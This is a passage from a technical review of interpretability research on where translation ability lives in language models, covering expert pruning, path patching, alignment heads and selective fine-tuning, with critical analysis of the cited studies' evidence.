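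Martin and colleagues attribute the transfer between languages to a high overlap in the selected experts, which they put at around 0.6 when 75% of the experts are removed. The overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. How the figure compares with chance depends on whether the sets contain the experts that pruning kept or those it removed. With 32 experts, two random sets of eight kept experts would share two on average and cover 14 between them, an overlap of about 0.14. The corresponding sets of 24 removed experts would share 18 and cover 30, an overlap of 0.6, so the reported figure would be no better than chance if it referred to removed experts.

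The study's appendix makes clear that the "0.6" refers to kept experts. On average, the experts kept for both languages in a pair make up .740 of those kept for either, against .161 for random sets with the same number of experts in each layer. This means that about 163 of the 192 experts kept for one language are also kept for the other. The experts kept for all four languages make up .576 of those kept for any of them, against .011 by chance, and the .576 is probably the source of the "0.6".

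So a shared core of experts exists, but it may not be specific to translation, because all four calibration sets contain the same English source sentences and the same kind of instruction. Rasymas and Kvedaras calibrated on English text and Lithuanian text, with no translation in either. When they removed 50% of experts, the overlap between the kept sets was .64 to .78, depending on the model, compared with .33 expected by chance. At the same removal level, Martin and colleagues found an overlap of .794, compared with .436 by chance. Different languages appear to rely on many of the same experts whether or not the model is translating.

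### Looping and malformed output

Heavily pruned models often produce no translation because they loop, break the output format or stop without a final answer. gpt-oss-20b is particularly prone to this because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Martin and colleagues capped the whole output at 2,048 tokens, so a model that got stuck in its reasoning never reached the translation. Every attempt failed when 87.5% of the experts were removed. For German, such failures became common at lower levels of pruning when every layer lost the same share of experts than when the share varied by layer. This suggests that varying the share helps mainly by keeping the output stable.

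When the pruned models did produce a translation, it often still scored well. Martin and colleagues conclude that pruning tends to disrupt how a model carries out the task more than its ability to translate, though they acknowledge that the successful outputs are a biased sample. The bias could be substantial if the sentences a pruned model can still finish are the easy ones.

Compressed models fail in a similar way on other kinds of task, so losing track of the task seems to be a general consequence of expert compression. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) compressed models by removing or merging experts and then had them write marketing emails as structured web pages. Failures such as invalid formatting, broken layouts and runaway text accounted for about 90% to 95% of each significant loss in quality.

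For Lithuanian, though, removing the wrong experts damaged the models' ability to write the language as well as their ability to stick to the task. When Rasymas and Kvedaras looked only at the sentences that their English-calibrated models had finished, translation into Lithuanian was still 16.7 chrF++ points worse, compared with 22.7 for all sentences. Runaway output therefore explained only about a quarter of the loss. Nearly a third of the words in the finished translations looked Lithuanian but appeared in none of the reference translations or the intact models' output. Some were probably rare but correct forms, but many were errors, such as "aiščiai" for *aiškiai* ("clearly").

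### Recovery tuning

If pruning mainly destabilises the output, a little training should repair much of the damage. Martin and colleagues tried two kinds of training, both of which updated all the remaining parameters. The first used the FLORES development sentences and their human translations. In the second, distillation, the pruned model learned to reproduce the intact model's translations of 10,000 English passages, which were divided among German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin.

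Distillation worked better overall. At 69% removal, it raised the FLORES average for those five languages from .859 to .904. At 87.5% removal, where the untrained model had failed on every input, it produced a usable translator scoring .871. Training only on translation out of English also improved translation into English, while training in the other direction did not transfer as well.

According to the abstract, a short round of tuning lets the model recover its baseline performance with 75% of the experts removed. The results do not support this as a general claim. The distilled model scored .902 on FLORES, against .942 for the intact model, and .789 on WMT24++, against .830. A gap of .04 is not huge, but it is several times what one could dismiss as marginal. The loss also varies a lot by language, as the FLORES results at 75% removal show:

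| Language | Tuning data | Change, from English | Change, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Distilled | −.018 | −.005 |
| Spanish | Distilled | −.036 | −.014 |
| Japanese | Distilled | −.067 | −.015 |
| Mandarin | Distilled | −.073 | −.062 |
| Russian | Distilled | −.094 | −.012 |
| Bengali | FLORES | −.079 | −.086 |
| Egyptian Arabic | FLORES | −.102 | −.057 |

German-to-English translation effectively returns to its baseline, and translation from Russian, Spanish and Japanese into English comes close. Translation out of English remains clearly worse for every language except German, probably because writing a language is harder than reading it, which is also Martin and colleagues' explanation.

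Bengali and Egyptian Arabic started from lower scores and recovered less. A separate model distilled for these two languages, still with 75% of the experts removed, gained only about .012 on average over tuning with FLORES. Only 0.05% of its translations failed outright, compared with 0.97% for the intact model, but it still translated noticeably worse. For these languages, then, pruning removed some of the ability to translate well, not just the ability to complete a translation.

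Models given recovery tuning are always weaker evidence of sufficiency than models pruned without further training. Ten thousand examples are far too few to teach five languages from scratch, so most of the 4.2-billion-parameter model's ability in them must have survived the pruning. It is less clear how much of that ability was in the chosen experts, because the attention heads and word vectors were kept too. The obvious control is a model with randomly chosen experts and the same training, but Martin and colleagues report no such test.

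The 2026 WMT task independently tested the team's models on text the team had not seen. The team entered a separate specialist model for each language, tuned on synthetic translations and with expert weights stored at four bits each. The table compares these models with Gemma 3 12B, the dense model that most other teams compressed. Higher COMET-Kiwi scores and lower MetricX scores are better.

| Model | File size | COMET-Kiwi | MetricX |
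|---|---|---|---|
| **English–Chinese** | | | |
| gpt-oss-20b, 81% of experts removed | 5.2 GiB | 72.4 | 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 87.5% removed | 4.6 GiB | 68.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, intact | 22.7 GiB | 77.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, rounded to four bits | 6.0 GiB | 75.7 | 2.8 |
| **English–Egyptian Arabic** | | | |
| gpt-oss-20b, 69% of experts removed | 6.3 GiB | 62.0 | 5.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 75% removed | 5.7 GiB | 60.8 | 6.1 |
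| gpt-oss-20b, 81% removed | 5.2 GiB | 56.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, intact | 22.7 GiB | 61.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, rounded to four bits | 6.0 GiB | 62.1 | 5.5 |

For Chinese, these specialists score far higher than the version of Gemma that lost half of its MLP channels, even after that model's recovery tuning. For Egyptian Arabic, the specialist with 81% of its experts removed scores slightly below that model on COMET-Kiwi, and the other two score only a few points above it. Gowda and colleagues give no score for the intact gpt-oss-20b, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to pruning. The practical case for pruning is modest, because the four-bit Gemma, which is similar in size, translated better into Chinese and about as well into Egyptian Arabic. It also ran almost ten times as fast as the fastest specialist, although the two used different software.

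### Whether the retained experts are specific to translation

Martin and colleagues tested whether the retained experts are necessary by reversing their method. Deleting the experts with the highest routing mass first did more harm than deleting experts at random. Keeping the fewest experts in the layers with the greatest divergence between languages was also worse than cutting every layer equally. Doing both made translation collapse earliest. When every layer is cut equally, the top quarter of experts by routing mass is exactly the set that the normal method retains at 75% removal. The results are therefore good evidence that the retained experts are necessary as a group, although the team did not test them one by one.

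The collapse is less informative than it may seem, because experts with a high routing mass handle a large share of the computation, and removing them would presumably harm any task. Some experts are also vital for reasons unrelated to the content of the text. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made it produce repetitive, uninformative text. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 89.6 to 42.4 and its average over nine tests fell from 70.2 to 55.0, whereas removing three random experts changed nothing.

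These "super experts" produce a few extremely large internal values that attention heads in later layers depend on to distribute their attention. Su and colleagues found the same super experts with every kind of text they used. A test of translation, or of almost any other ability, would show that they are necessary. They also make random removal a rather weak baseline for Qwen, since deleting a random half of the experts in each layer would spare all three only one time in eight. Su and colleagues did not examine gpt-oss-20b, so it is unclear whether random pruning fails in that model for the same reason.

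Showing that the remaining experts are exclusive to translation requires evidence from other tasks, and Martin and colleagues list the lack of such evidence among the study's limitations. In the model card *ESTS GPT-OSS English-to-Egyptian-Arabic Specialist (avg-k=26)*, the developer oceanusm cautions that removing so many experts may degrade unrelated abilities, but gives no measurements. If the pruned model were nearly as good at mathematics as at translation, calling it a translation subnetwork would be misleading, because it would be a smaller general-purpose model.

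Other abilities may also survive the removal of half of the experts. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned the same gpt-oss-20b using general calibration text. For each layer, they searched for the set of experts that best reproduced the layer's original output. With about half of the experts removed, the model still matched the intact one on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the pattern was similar across subjects. The comparison may favour the pruned models. The intact model scored only 56% on the broadest test, and some pruned versions scored higher, which suggests that something in the set-up lowered the intact model's score. Even so, if general knowledge can survive the loss of half of the experts, then translation surviving it is weak evidence of specialisation.

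Lasby and colleagues found much the same in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used REAP to remove half of the experts, calibrating on text from the domain they were testing. The model's average score fell from .558 to .541 on coding and from .887 to .857 on mathematics. Creative writing fell further, from .811 to .718. When they calibrated on general web text instead, coding performance collapsed, and some of the models they tested could no longer write coherent code. So experts differ in which tasks they matter for, and coding ability depends on which half is kept. Nobody has reported how far the experts kept for coding overlap with those kept for translation.

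Martin and colleagues could also have ranked experts on text that contains no translation and then tested translation, but none of their controls does this. All three of their rankings used translations as calibration text, and random removal uses no text. If ranking on ordinary German and English prose selected the same experts, the method would have found the experts for handling German and English, and translation would be just one of the abilities they support.

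The Lithuanian study comes close to this missing control. Besides English text, Rasymas and Kvedaras calibrated on Lithuanian encyclopedia articles and parliamentary speeches, presented as answers to a request to write a passage of text. The calibration data contained no translations. Removing a quarter of the experts changed chrF++ scores for translation between English and Lithuanian by at most 1.1 points, in both directions and for all four models. With half of its experts removed, Qwen3.6 still scored 53.5 to 53.6 for translation into Lithuanian, compared with 54.0 when intact.

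This result is hard to reconcile with a large group of experts that only translation uses. REAP gives a score of zero to any expert that the calibration text never reaches, and removes it first. It would therefore have removed experts active only during translation before any others, yet translation survived. An expert that rarely runs on ordinary prose can still get a high REAP score, so a few translation specialists could have been kept. Qwen3.6 was also the most robust of the four models, whereas Gemma 4 collapsed at 50% removal whatever the calibration text. The study has no version calibrated on translations, which might have done better, particularly at the 70% or 75% removal where Martin and colleagues' models begin to fail. Running both kinds of calibration on gpt-oss-20b at those levels would be a fairly decisive test that takes little compute.

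## Tracing word translation to attention heads, and training only those heads

Expert pruning does not show how many attention heads translation needs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for the important heads in LLaMA-2-7B, a dense model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied the simplest case, translating a single word, and measured how much each component contributed to the answer. They then trained only the heads they had found.

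### Path patching

Suppose the prompt is: Translate "cloud" into Chinese. The right answer is 云. A corrupted version replaces the name of the language: Translate "cloud" into Nothing. The two prompts have the same structure and the same source word, but only the original is a sensible request for a translation. Path patching uses the pair to test one component at a time. For an attention head, it works like this:

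1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every component.
2. Run the original prompt again, but replace the head's output at the last token with its output from the corrupted prompt.
3. Hold all the other heads at their saved outputs from the original prompt, and let the MLP layers recompute theirs.
4. Measure the change in the model's score for 云.

If s is the original score and s′ is the score after patching, the effect is

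δ = (s′ − s) / s,

averaged over many words and prompts. A fall from 20 to 19 would be an effect of −5%.

Path patching holds the other heads fixed, whereas ordinary activation patching lets later heads react to the change. Holding them fixed isolates the patched head's direct effect on the answer. Researchers can then work backwards, looking for the earlier heads that feed the important ones, until they have a full circuit. But *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of how language models process different languages, points out that path patching alone only identifies important heads.

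Zhang's team used words that are a single token in both languages, mostly nouns, so that the model had to predict only one token. They had 139 words for Chinese and 115 to 120 each for German, Russian and French. In some corrupted prompts, they kept the language but changed the task, for example by asking how to "eat" a word in Chinese or what colour it is.

This design probably makes translation look sparser than it is. Both prompts contain "cloud", so a head that copies the word's meaning to the last token regardless of the instruction would have the same output in both runs. Patching that head would change nothing, even if the model could not translate without it. The test picks out heads whose output depends on the request for a translation. When the corrupted prompt omits the language name, these will tend to include heads that carry the choice of output language.

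Patching only the last token also leaves out anything that heads compute at earlier positions, such as the source word's meaning in context. Changes at those positions could not reach the last token anyway, because the other heads are held fixed. Both gaps mainly affect the part of translation that involves understanding the source text.

The published version of the study refines the method. A head's output is a vector, and some of it has nothing to do with translation, so replacing all of it adds noise. According to a third-party summary of *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, the team compared outputs on many pairs of prompts to find the directions that consistently differ when the prompt asks for a translation. They then patched only those directions:

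ã = WWᵀa₋ + (I − WWᵀ)a₊

Here a₊ is the head's output on the original prompt, a₋ is its output on the corrupted one, and the columns of W span the translation-related directions. If a₊ is (3, 5), a₋ is (1, 2), and only the first coordinate relates to translation, the patched output is (1, 5). Ordinary path patching would use (1, 2).

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found that patching selected directions can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. If this changes the answer, an experimenter can wrongly conclude that the pathway produced the original answer. Removing whole heads is therefore an important check, and Zhang and colleagues did this too.

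### Few heads, but large MLP layers

Fewer than 5% of LLaMA-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads changed the right word's score by more than 1%. These heads are mostly in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. The team found similar sparsity in LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and for lower-resource languages such as Swahili and Bengali. *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) used a different causal measure. It also found that, in the two LLaMA-2 models, translation between English and German or Chinese depended on overlapping sets of middle-layer heads.

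Some of the figures changed between the preprint and the published version, though the overall picture did not:

| Result for LLaMA-2-7B | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in important heads between pairs that share a language | over 60% | over 70% |
| Overlap between a language pair and its reverse | over 70% | over 60% |
| Effect of the last MLP layer on the right word's score | 70% | up to 50% |

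Both sets of overlap figures are far above chance, since two random sets of 51 heads would share only two or three. The important heads are therefore largely the same across languages. As with the overlap in experts, this does not show that they are specific to translation, because the prompts for different languages also share their wording.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the important heads by what they attend to. Source heads attend to the word to be translated. Indicator heads attend to the parts of the prompt that specify the task, such as "Chinese:". Positional heads track token order. Only the combination of these functions looks specific to translation, because a model needs to read the instruction and follow token order in almost any task, and it also needs to retrieve a word such as "cloud" when asked for a synonym or a definition.

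The team tested whether the heads are necessary by switching off more and more of them. Accuracy on word translation fell from 90% to below 30%, whereas switching off random heads changed it by less than two percentage points. This is strong evidence that the heads, as a group, are necessary for this task. Random heads are a fairly weak control, however, because most heads have little effect on any single prediction. A better control would be heads that matter just as much for another one-word task, such as naming a country's capital. There would be a real case that the translation heads are exclusive to translation if switching them off didn't affect naming capitals, and switching off the heads for naming capitals didn't affect translation.

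The MLP layers are much less sparse. Most of those after layer 15 had a noticeable effect on the answer, and switching off the important ones also caused a large drop in accuracy. The team interprets the heads as gathering the source word and the instruction, and the MLP layers as turning these into an English-like intermediate representation and then into the target word.

The last MLP layer's effect, 70% or 50%, does not measure how much of the translation that layer performs. Adding the same amount to the score of every token in the vocabulary would change all of these percentages without changing the model's probabilities. That layer also feeds almost directly into the final scores on every task, so a large effect is unsurprising.

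Translation looks much less localised when measured by parameters instead of components. Each head in LLaMA-2-7B has about 2.1 million parameters, so 51 heads have about 0.11 billion, or 1.6% of the model. A single MLP layer has 0.135 billion, and the 16 or so MLP layers after layer 15 have about 2.2 billion, roughly a third of the model. Even if only most of these layers matter, the components that Zhang and colleagues identified for translating a single word are a large part of the network, so only the heads can fairly be called sparse. This count also excludes anything that their method could not detect.

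### Training only the chosen heads

Zhang's team then trained LLaMA-2-7B on human translations in three ways: updating all the parameters, only the chosen heads, or the same number of parameters in randomly selected components. They tested the models on whole texts from the 2023 and 2024 WMT conferences, which is a much harder task than translating single nouns. The table gives BLEU scores, and the last column compares the improvement from training the random components with that from training the chosen heads.

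| Direction | Untrained | All parameters | Chosen heads | Random heads | Random gain / chosen gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 24.8 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 32.5 | 63% |
| Chinese–English | 15.6 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 16.9 | 23% |
| Russian–English | 20.2 | 25.8 | 27.8 | 23.7 | 46% |
| English–German | 13.0 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 22.7 | 66% |
| English–Chinese | 17.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 26.4 | 69% |
| English–Russian | 12.8 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 15.8 | 41% |

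Training the chosen heads improves translation more than training random heads in every direction, so path patching did find better places to train. But most of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the right heads. For German to English, training random heads gives 63% of the improvement that training the chosen heads gives. By COMET, which depends less on exact wording, it gives between 63% and 85% in all six directions.

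A likely reason is that the model could already translate better than its original scores suggest. LLaMA-2-7B is a base model, with no training in following instructions, so the translation training probably taught it to carry out the task reliably, and many different sets of parameters can learn that. It's implausible that a few per cent of its parameters, chosen at random, learned enough German to raise BLEU from 13.0 to 22.7.

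The evidence for the chosen heads is strongest in Chinese-to-English translation. Training just eight of them, about 0.25% of the model, raised BLEU from 15.6 to 18.7, while training random heads reached 16.9 with at least eight times as many trained parameters. Training 16 chosen heads raised the score to 20.0 and training 64 raised it to 21.3, after which adding more made no difference. The English-to-Chinese result is less clear because the preprint gives two scores for the chosen heads, 30.7 in the main results and 27.6 in an appendix. If the lower score is correct, random heads would provide 89% of the improvement, and the chosen heads would do worse than full training.

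The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of which heads are trained from the effect of which layers they are in. The important heads cluster in the middle of the network, while a random selection would normally be spread across all layers. If training works better in the middle layers, random heads from those layers might do nearly as well. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the important ones would test this.

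It is unclear how many parameters the team trained. They describe the chosen set as 64 heads, but the main results list 0.27 billion trained parameters, which corresponds to 128 heads, or 4% of the model. Sixty-four heads at 2.1 million parameters each come to 0.134 billion, or 2%, and the team's own comparison of different numbers of heads gives the same figure. The Chinese–English scores in the main results are closer to those of the 64-head run, but the training speed matches the 128-head run. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, because the two runs scored 21.3 and 21.1.

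Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The untrained model scored 45.9.

| Parameters trained | MMLU after training into English | MMLU after training out of English |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42.6 | 40.2 |
| Chosen heads | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| Random heads | 45.9 | 46.1 |

Training the chosen heads left the model's general knowledge intact, which is useful for anyone who wants to improve translation without weakening the model's other abilities. Training random heads did no harm either, so this result does not show that the chosen heads are used only for translation. The model apparently kept its other abilities because the training changed so little of it.

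Full training is also a weak benchmark here. When the team trained all of Mistral-7B's parameters on translation into English, the model's MMLU score fell from 62.7 to 40.3, which suggests that the training settings were far from ideal. The team also scaled up the gradients more in layers where it trained fewer heads, so full and selective training differed in more than the choice of parameters.

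Selective training also helped with a language pair that was not used to choose the heads. Training the heads identified for English-to-Chinese translation raised BLEU for English to Czech from 4.4 to 20.8, compared with 20.2 for full training. Training randomly chosen heads again produced much of this gain, with a score of 15.8.

Training MLP layers as well as attention heads improved translation slightly but harmed other abilities. For Chinese to English, BLEU rose from 21.3 with 64 heads to 22.1 with five MLP layers added and 22.5 with all MLP layers added. MMLU fell from 45.8 to 44.2 and then to 42.8. This fits the view that the MLP layers contribute to translation but also hold much of what the model needs for other tasks.

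### Token alignment heads

A single-word prompt has only one word to translate, but in a sentence the model also has to find the right source word at each step. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that find this word. They checked directly whether each head attends to the right place, instead of measuring how much it affects the output.

A summary of *Token Alignment Heads* describes the procedure. GPT-4o first matched each token of a translation to its source token, and the team kept only the matches in which it had high confidence. As the model under study generated a translation, they recorded whether each head gave its greatest attention weight to the matching source token. The translation score of head h is

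TS(h) = g(h) / m,

where m is the number of generated tokens with a known source token and g(h) is the number for which the head's attention peaked on it. If 20 tokens have known sources and the head picks the right one 13 times, its score is 0.65. Any head that averages above 0.1 counts as a token alignment head. That is a low bar, since a head can qualify while looking somewhere else nine times out of ten.

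Relying on one language model to match the tokens seems unlikely to bias the selection much. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) scored a related type of head using alignments from two language models. For Chinese, 13 of the top 15 heads and 98 of the top 100 were the same with both.

Liu's team found token alignment heads in every model they examined, both dense and mixture-of-experts, from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. These made up less than 8% of all heads, and about 3% in one version of Mistral-7B. Most were in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 heads for different language pairs usually overlapped by more than 0.8, on the measure Martin and colleagues applied to experts.

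Finding these heads requires examining them one by one, because averaging attention can easily hide a few well-aligned heads. *Salute the Classic* (2024) averaged attention across all 32 layers of a Llama-2 model trained for translation and found no word alignment. In its German example, almost every English token attended most to the same source word, "in".

Switching off the token alignment heads severely damaged translation, with losses of more than 17 BLEU points and 25 chrF++ points in the worst cases, while switching off random other heads had almost no effect. With its top 30 alignment heads disabled, Llama-3.1-8B copied the English source word for word. It could still process the source in order and write fluent text, which suggests that the heads are needed specifically to map a source word to its equivalent in another language.

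Liu and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on whether the heads are exclusive to translation, because they tested the models with those heads disabled on other multilingual tasks. Scores fell by up to about 10 points on translated versions of HellaSwag and ARC, which test common sense and school science. On XNLI and XCOPA, which test whether one sentence follows from another and which event caused another, scores fell minimally, and often less than when random heads were disabled. So the heads are not exclusive to translation, though they matter much more for some tasks than for others.

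The size of the contrast is hard to judge because a drop in chrF++ is not on the same scale as a drop in accuracy. Choosing between two or three answers also doesn't require a model to keep its place in a source text while writing. Correcting grammar and rewriting a passage in simpler English do require this, so if disabling the alignment heads left those abilities intact, there would be much stronger evidence that the heads are specialised for translation.

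Liu's team also traced how the heads develop by training a model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. Within the first 8,000 training steps, the share of alignment heads rose to about 8%, and the chrF++ score for translation rose from 12.6 to 45.8. The share then settled at about 5% before slowly falling to 2.6%. The early rise is consistent with translation depending on these heads, but the timing alone is weak evidence because many abilities improve quickly at the start of training.

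The heads have proved useful for selecting training data. Liu and colleagues scored each text by how much harder it became to predict when they disabled the top 20 alignment heads:

score(x) = average over the tokens of x of (loss with the heads disabled − loss with the heads intact)

Text scores highly when the heads help the model predict it, as one would expect when a passage appears next to its translation. The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different amounts of the highest-scoring 1.3% of its multilingual data. Leaving this data out lowered the chrF++ score from 43.9 to 41.3, and including it three times raised the score to 46.7. Performance on a multilingual test of story comprehension barely changed. The method finds text that teaches translation, but a simpler filter for bilingual passages might find much of the same text, so the result adds little evidence about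 where translation is located.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses alignment heads for simultaneous translation, in which a system has to start translating before the speaker has finished. The system repeatedly prompts Gemma-4 E4B to continue the translation, then checks which source word each new word attends to. It keeps the new words until one attends to a part of the speech that it has not yet received in full, and discards the rest. For each language pair, it uses the eight heads with the highest translation scores, out of the model's 336.

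For English to German, these eight heads pointed to the right source token 90.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for all 336 heads. The gap was even larger for Chinese and Italian. Yet the choice of heads barely affected translation quality, with xCOMET scores of 0.879 for the eight heads and 0.885 for all of them. The main benefit of using only eight was speed, because using all the heads added about 0.1 seconds of delay, or 0.18 seconds when computing time is included. So a few heads align words more accurately than the full set, but the full set was accurate enough for this system.

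In their results, the selected heads also fit the description of a dedicated alignment mechanism only loosely. On average, only about 17% of these heads' attention from the new words went to the source text, and most of the rest went to the instructions and the translation so far. The heads were also in Gemma's later layers, whereas Liu's team had usually found them in the middle layers. Because the system only reads the heads' attention, its success, like a probe's, does not show that translation depends on those heads.

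### Training neurons for particular languages

Selective training can also target the MLP layers. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, trained individual neurons that respond mainly to particular languages. They worked with 12 languages that have relatively little training data, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. For each neuron, they measured how often it fires on text in each language, converted these rates into shares pₖ that sum to 1, and calculated the entropy

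H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

A neuron that fires only for Welsh has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally often for all 12 languages has the maximum of log 12, or about 2.5. The team kept the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they also fired often enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, these sets contained 0.2% to 0.9% of the model's parameters, depending on the language, and most of the neurons were in the upper layers.

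The team then trained each set on up to 100 million tokens of ordinary web text in its language, without the translation pairs that Zhang's team used. They also trained an equally large set of randomly chosen MLP neurons. The table gives averages over the 12 languages for Llama-3.1-8B, with BLEU scores for translation on FLORES and accuracy for the other tests. Belebele tests reading comprehension in the target language.

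| Parameters trained | Into English | From English | Belebele | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 11.6 | 66.5 | 58.1 |
| All | 11.4 | 9.3 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| Chosen neurons | 31.4 | 16.6 | 66.8 | 57.5 |
| Random neurons | 31.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 | 52.5 |

Training the random neurons gave about 85% of the translation improvement that training the chosen ones did, in both directions. On a second translation test, OPUS-100, the random neurons did slightly better than the chosen ones for translation into English. Full training made the model worse at everything, including translation, so it is not informative that selective training beat it.

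The choice of neurons mattered much more for keeping the model's other abilities. Training random neurons lowered the MMLU score by 5.6 points, compared with 0.6 for the chosen ones, and also harmed reading comprehension in the languages the team was trying to improve. But in the experiment on heads, training random heads didn't lower the MMLU score. The two studies used different models, training text and learning rates, so it's unclear whether the difference comes from training neurons instead of heads.

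Gurgurov and colleagues selected neurons by language, not by any connection with translation, and trained them on text in one language at a time. Translation still improved, especially out of English, where the model has to write the less familiar language. This would be expected if a model translates largely by using its general ability to read and write each language. Training random neurons gave nearly the same result, so the experiment cannot show where in the model that ability is located.

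## Tracing whole-sentence translation to attention heads

When a model translates a single word, its answer is often complete after one token, so the effect of a patch can be measured there. A sentence takes many tokens, and different information matters at different points. Beginning a French translation with "Le" settles the language but reveals almost nothing about the meaning. After a few words, the model can tell from the text so far which language to continue in, so patching a head that carries the choice of language may have no visible effect.

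In the most thorough attempt to solve this problem, Lasnier and colleagues divided translation into two subtasks: choosing the output language and preserving the meaning of the source. They looked for the attention heads that perform each one.

### Two kinds of corrupted prompt

Each of their prompts gave five source sentences with their translations, then a sixth sentence to translate. The prompts contained no instruction, so the model had to infer the task from the examples. The team corrupted the examples in two ways. Here is a made-up English-to-French version with two examples and "The cat sleeps." as the sentence to translate.

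| Prompt | Answer to "The dog barks." | Answer to "I like tea." |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Le chien aboie. | J'aime le thé. |
| Mixed languages | El perro ladra. | お茶が好きです。 |
| Unrelated sentences | Il pleut ce matin. | La gare est fermée. |

In the mixed-language prompt, every answer is a correct translation but none is in French, so the prompt shows the task but not the target language. A head is a language head if restoring its clean output on this prompt makes the right French token more likely. In the unrelated-sentence prompt, every answer is in French but none means the same as its source, which removes the evidence that the task is translation. Heads that pass the same restoration test on this prompt are translation heads.

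The text to translate is the same in every prompt, as in the single-word experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The method is therefore suited to finding heads that carry information about the task, but it can miss heads that process the source sentence.

### Choosing the token to patch

To decide where to patch, Lasnier's team gave the model the human translation one token at a time. At each position i, they compared its predictions for the next token after the clean prompt c and after the corrupted prompt c̃. They chose the position where the predictions differed most:

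i* = the i that maximises D( P(· | c, y₍<i₎) ‖ P(· | c̃, y₍<i₎) )

Here y₍<i₎ is the human translation before position i, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over every token t in the vocabulary. D is 0 when the two predictions are identical.

Suppose that the clean prompt gives "Le" a probability of 0.8 and the Spanish "El" 0.2, while the mixed-language prompt reverses these figures. The divergence at the first token is 0.83. After "Le", the two prompts might give "chat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, and the divergence falls to about 0.01. The predictions differ most at the first token, so that is where to look for language heads. With unrelated sentences instead, the predictions would probably differ most at "chat", because "Le" could reasonably start almost any French sentence.

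The team then patched one head at a time at the chosen position and measured

Δ = log p(y* | c̃, y₍<i*₎, head output set to ā) − log p(y* | c̃, y₍<i*₎),

where y* is the correct token at that position and ā is the head's average output over many clean prompts. A patch that doubles the correct token's probability has a Δ of 0.69. Because ā averages over many different sentences, it can contain very little about any one of them.

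The elaborate rule for choosing where to patch made little difference to which heads were found, so the heads are not a by-product of that rule. In Gemma 3 4B, patching at the first token of the French translation identified the same top two language heads. Patching at the third token or at random positions also gave similar top heads of both kinds.

### Few heads, in two mostly separate sets

Lasnier and colleagues studied Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, three small Qwen3 models, two Llama 3.2 models and LLaMA-2-7B. All were base models. The study covered 20 translation directions, to and from English for each of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof.

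In Gemma 3 12B, only five to ten heads, which the team puts at fewer than 1% of the total, had a markedly larger effect than the rest. They were largely the same heads in all 20 directions. The language heads and translation heads were mostly different. For the top 5% of each kind, the Jaccard index, the overlap measure Martin and colleagues applied to experts, was 0.13. This means about 23% of the heads in each set were also in the other. That is more overlap than chance would predict, since two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.03. The index was usually below 0.2 in the other models too.

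The pattern was less clear where a model translated badly. In the smallest Gemma, many heads had an effect, and restoring some of them made the right token less likely. The Qwen3 models write Swahili poorly, and almost no head stood out for that language. For Wolof, Gemma 12B's important heads were much the same as for other languages, but their effects were smaller. A small set of heads therefore seems to be clearly important when a model translates well.

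*Focusing on Language* (2025) provides further evidence for language heads. It estimated the importance of every head from a single forward and backward pass, and found both language-specific and language-general heads in Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The language-specific heads could help reduce output in the wrong language.

### Switching the heads off

To test whether the heads are necessary, Lasnier's team gave the models an explicit instruction to translate and set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero. In Gemma 3 12B, removing 1% of the heads was enough to do serious damage, but the effect depended on the direction of translation:

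| Heads removed | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses, and the output mixes languages | Quality declines gradually, and the output stays in English |
| Translation heads | Quality declines gradually, with omissions and copied source text | Quality drops sharply, but the output stays in English |

Removing randomly chosen heads did much less harm. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the large share of English in the training data. The model writes English by default, so it needs the language heads mainly when writing another language. This explanation also fits the patching results, where the language heads had smaller effects on translation into English.

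In one published example, with the language heads off, the translation began in French, switched to Spanish for "dióxido de carbono" and finished in English. In another, with the translation heads off, two sentences about the scientific method became one short French sentence about science trying to understand the world.

But the model could still translate some sentences. With the translation heads off, its French translation of a sentence about carbon emissions matched the human reference word for word. With the language heads off, it translated a sentence about diabetic mice entirely into French. Removing 1% of the heads makes failure much more common but doesn't make translation impossible. The language heads are nearly necessary for translation out of English, and the translation heads are nearly necessary for translation into English. The evidence that either set is necessary in the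 opposite direction is weaker.

### Translation without an instruction

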